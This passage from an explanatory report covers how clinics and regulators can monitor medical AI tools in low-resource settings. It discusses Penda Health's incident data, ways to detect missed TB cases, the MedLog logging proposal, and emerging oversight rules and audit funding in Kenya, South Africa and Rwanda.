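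Any member of Penda's staff can file a report when a patient comes to harm or nearly does. During the 2025 study they filed 12, about one for every 3,300 visits. Five were about patients whose officers had no AI and seven about patients whose officers had it. These numbers are far too small to compare, but individual reports can be very informative. Three concerned mistakes the tool had failed to prevent: a misdiagnosed ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. In three others, the officer had written down too little for any software to help, or the patient had left early.

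Korom and colleagues report that the AI's advice caused no harm in any of the 12 cases. That is weak evidence of safety, because people file a report only if they notice harm and connect it to the visit. In the later trial, where research staff phoned every patient, 31 of about 9,300 patients died or went to hospital, more than ten times the rate of incident reports. The two measures count different things, and many of those patients would have become seriously ill under any care. But a clinic that waits for reports will probably never hear about most of these patients.

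Disease registers can reveal some missed cases that nobody reports. A clinic could regularly check the TB register for people its X-ray software had cleared who later started treatment elsewhere. If the Kenyan man with the three-week cough appeared in the register four months after his score of 38, the software probably missed his TB.

A clinic that counts the software's misses by matching its patients to later diagnoses at other clinics will count too few. If the software misses ten people, other clinics diagnose six of them within a year, and the clinic matches four of those six names, it will count four misses. A rise from four one year to twelve the next would still be a warning, as long as matching had not improved in the meantime. But the warning would come months late, and the maker may have replaced the software by then.

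### Cases that everyone misses

Suppose two X-ray tools each miss 20 of 100 people with TB. Clinicians catch 15 of the people the first tool misses and none of those the second misses. The first tool leaves five people undiagnosed and has 15 recorded disagreements with clinicians. The second leaves 20 people undiagnosed but has no recorded disagreements, so it would look better if judged by disagreements alone.

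| What goes wrong | Shadow-mode log | Share flagged | Acceptance | Incident reports | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get far too many alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| An update doubles the missed cases | If clinicians catch them | Rarely | No | Rarely | Some, months later |
| Clinicians can see that the advice is wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| The tool misses what clinicians also miss | No | No | No | Rarely | Some, months later |

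Routine signals are weakest for the cases in the last row, and finding those cases sooner requires a reference test on people whom both the tool and the clinician have cleared. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers who don't know the tool's result check a random sample of cases where the tool and clinician agreed. They cite a study of breast X-rays in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

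A modest sample can catch a serious failure. If the clinic in the first table gave a $17 sputum test each month to 50 randomly chosen patients the software had cleared, it would spend about $10,200 a year. It would expect to find about eight missed cases a year if the software were working normally. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, it would expect three or four a month. A fall to 80% would take much longer to notice.

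### A shared log

Each of these checks depends on records of what the tool did, but often nobody keeps those records in a usable form. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record that software would create every time a medical AI model runs. For the coughing man, its nine fields would hold the time and place of the scan, the software version, the officer, the man's patient number, a link to his X-ray, the software's internal workings, the score of 38, what happened to him, and any comment from the officer.

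One of the four test sites was an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where doctors had complained that a warning system went off too often just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and the unit stopped sending those to doctors. The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. The longer a patient went without a blood test, the lower the system estimated the risk, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

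The team could find this fault because intensive care staff record when a patient deteriorates. In a primary care clinic, outcomes would often go unrecorded. Noori and colleagues accept that links to outcomes are often indirect and delayed, and suggest recording how strong each link is. Their only site in a lower-income country, a project in Ho Chi Minh City, followed 15 patients with tetanus.

To save storage, a clinic can keep detailed records only of riskier cases. If it judges risk by the tool's own score, it will keep the least detail about patients the tool wrongly cleared. Noori and colleagues also allow random sampling, which avoids this problem.

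### Who does the checking

Penda's managers set the alert thresholds, reviewed the incidents and decided how to use the left-in-red rate. No device regulator oversaw the tool. When Agweyu and colleagues prepared their trial, Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided the tool was outside its scope. Ethics committees and other Kenyan authorities approved the research, but their role is to protect the people in a study, not to monitor a product afterwards.

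The board has since published a guideline, The Star (2026) reported in April, that requires makers to prove that medical software is safe and accurate before selling it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The board also wants makers to train AI on Kenyan data. It is unclear whether the rules were final. Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called the guidance a draft that same week, and Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, described the board as still drafting rules in May. Ngugi reports that the strictest requirements would apply to tools that help diagnose or treat patients, which would probably include Penda's. It would still be hard to decide who must monitor the tool, because Penda designed it, another company supplies the records system it runs in, and OpenAI supplies the model.

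South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, has been more specific about monitoring. Its *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) tells manufacturers to track how their products perform in use. It suggests checking a sample of cases against ground truth, following patients' outcomes and recording when clinicians reject a tool's advice because of concerns about it. Manufacturers must report incidents that could have caused harm as well as those that did. But SAHPRA had not yet begun registering individual devices, so it licensed the companies instead. Checking cases against ground truth, which involves paying for tests, is also the hardest step for low-resource clinics.

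For higher-risk devices, SAHPRA also asks for proof of approval by one of six foreign regulators or of prequalification by WHO, which vets health products for countries that can't easily do it themselves. Rwanda has begun to build its own system, with Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025). Foreign approval saves a small regulator much work, but it is little guide to how a product will perform on local patients after its next update. The same is true of WHO's 2025 approval of six X-ray products.

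Wellcome's *EVAH* announces $60 million over three years from Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate health AI in low- and middle-income countries. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered up to $1 million for studies of tools early in deployment and up to $3 million for studies of their effects on health and health systems. Applicants had to be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and their tools had to have proved accurate in earlier validation studies. According to EVAH's *Research Projects*, the chosen projects include a randomised trial in two Indian states and a study of antibiotic advice in Uganda, and no further calls are planned. The grants run for at most two years, so a clinic that keeps using a tool will need other funding to monitor it.

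Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that checking is scarce mainly for lack of funding, because auditors appear where somebody pays for audits. They found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published in ten years on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, and no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa. The count appears to leave out clinical accuracy studies, such as those of X-ray software in Zambia and Tanzania, so it understates how much testing has been done. They write for Eticas, which carries out audits and would gain from more demand for them.

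They mainly propose that funders make independent evaluation a condition of paying for AI, which they say no major funder now does. EVAH funds evaluations for teams that apply, but it doesn't require anyone else to have their tool checked. A condition would reach deployers who would rather not know the results, if it also required publication. Eticas completed three full audits of systems in Latin America, but the public has seen only one.
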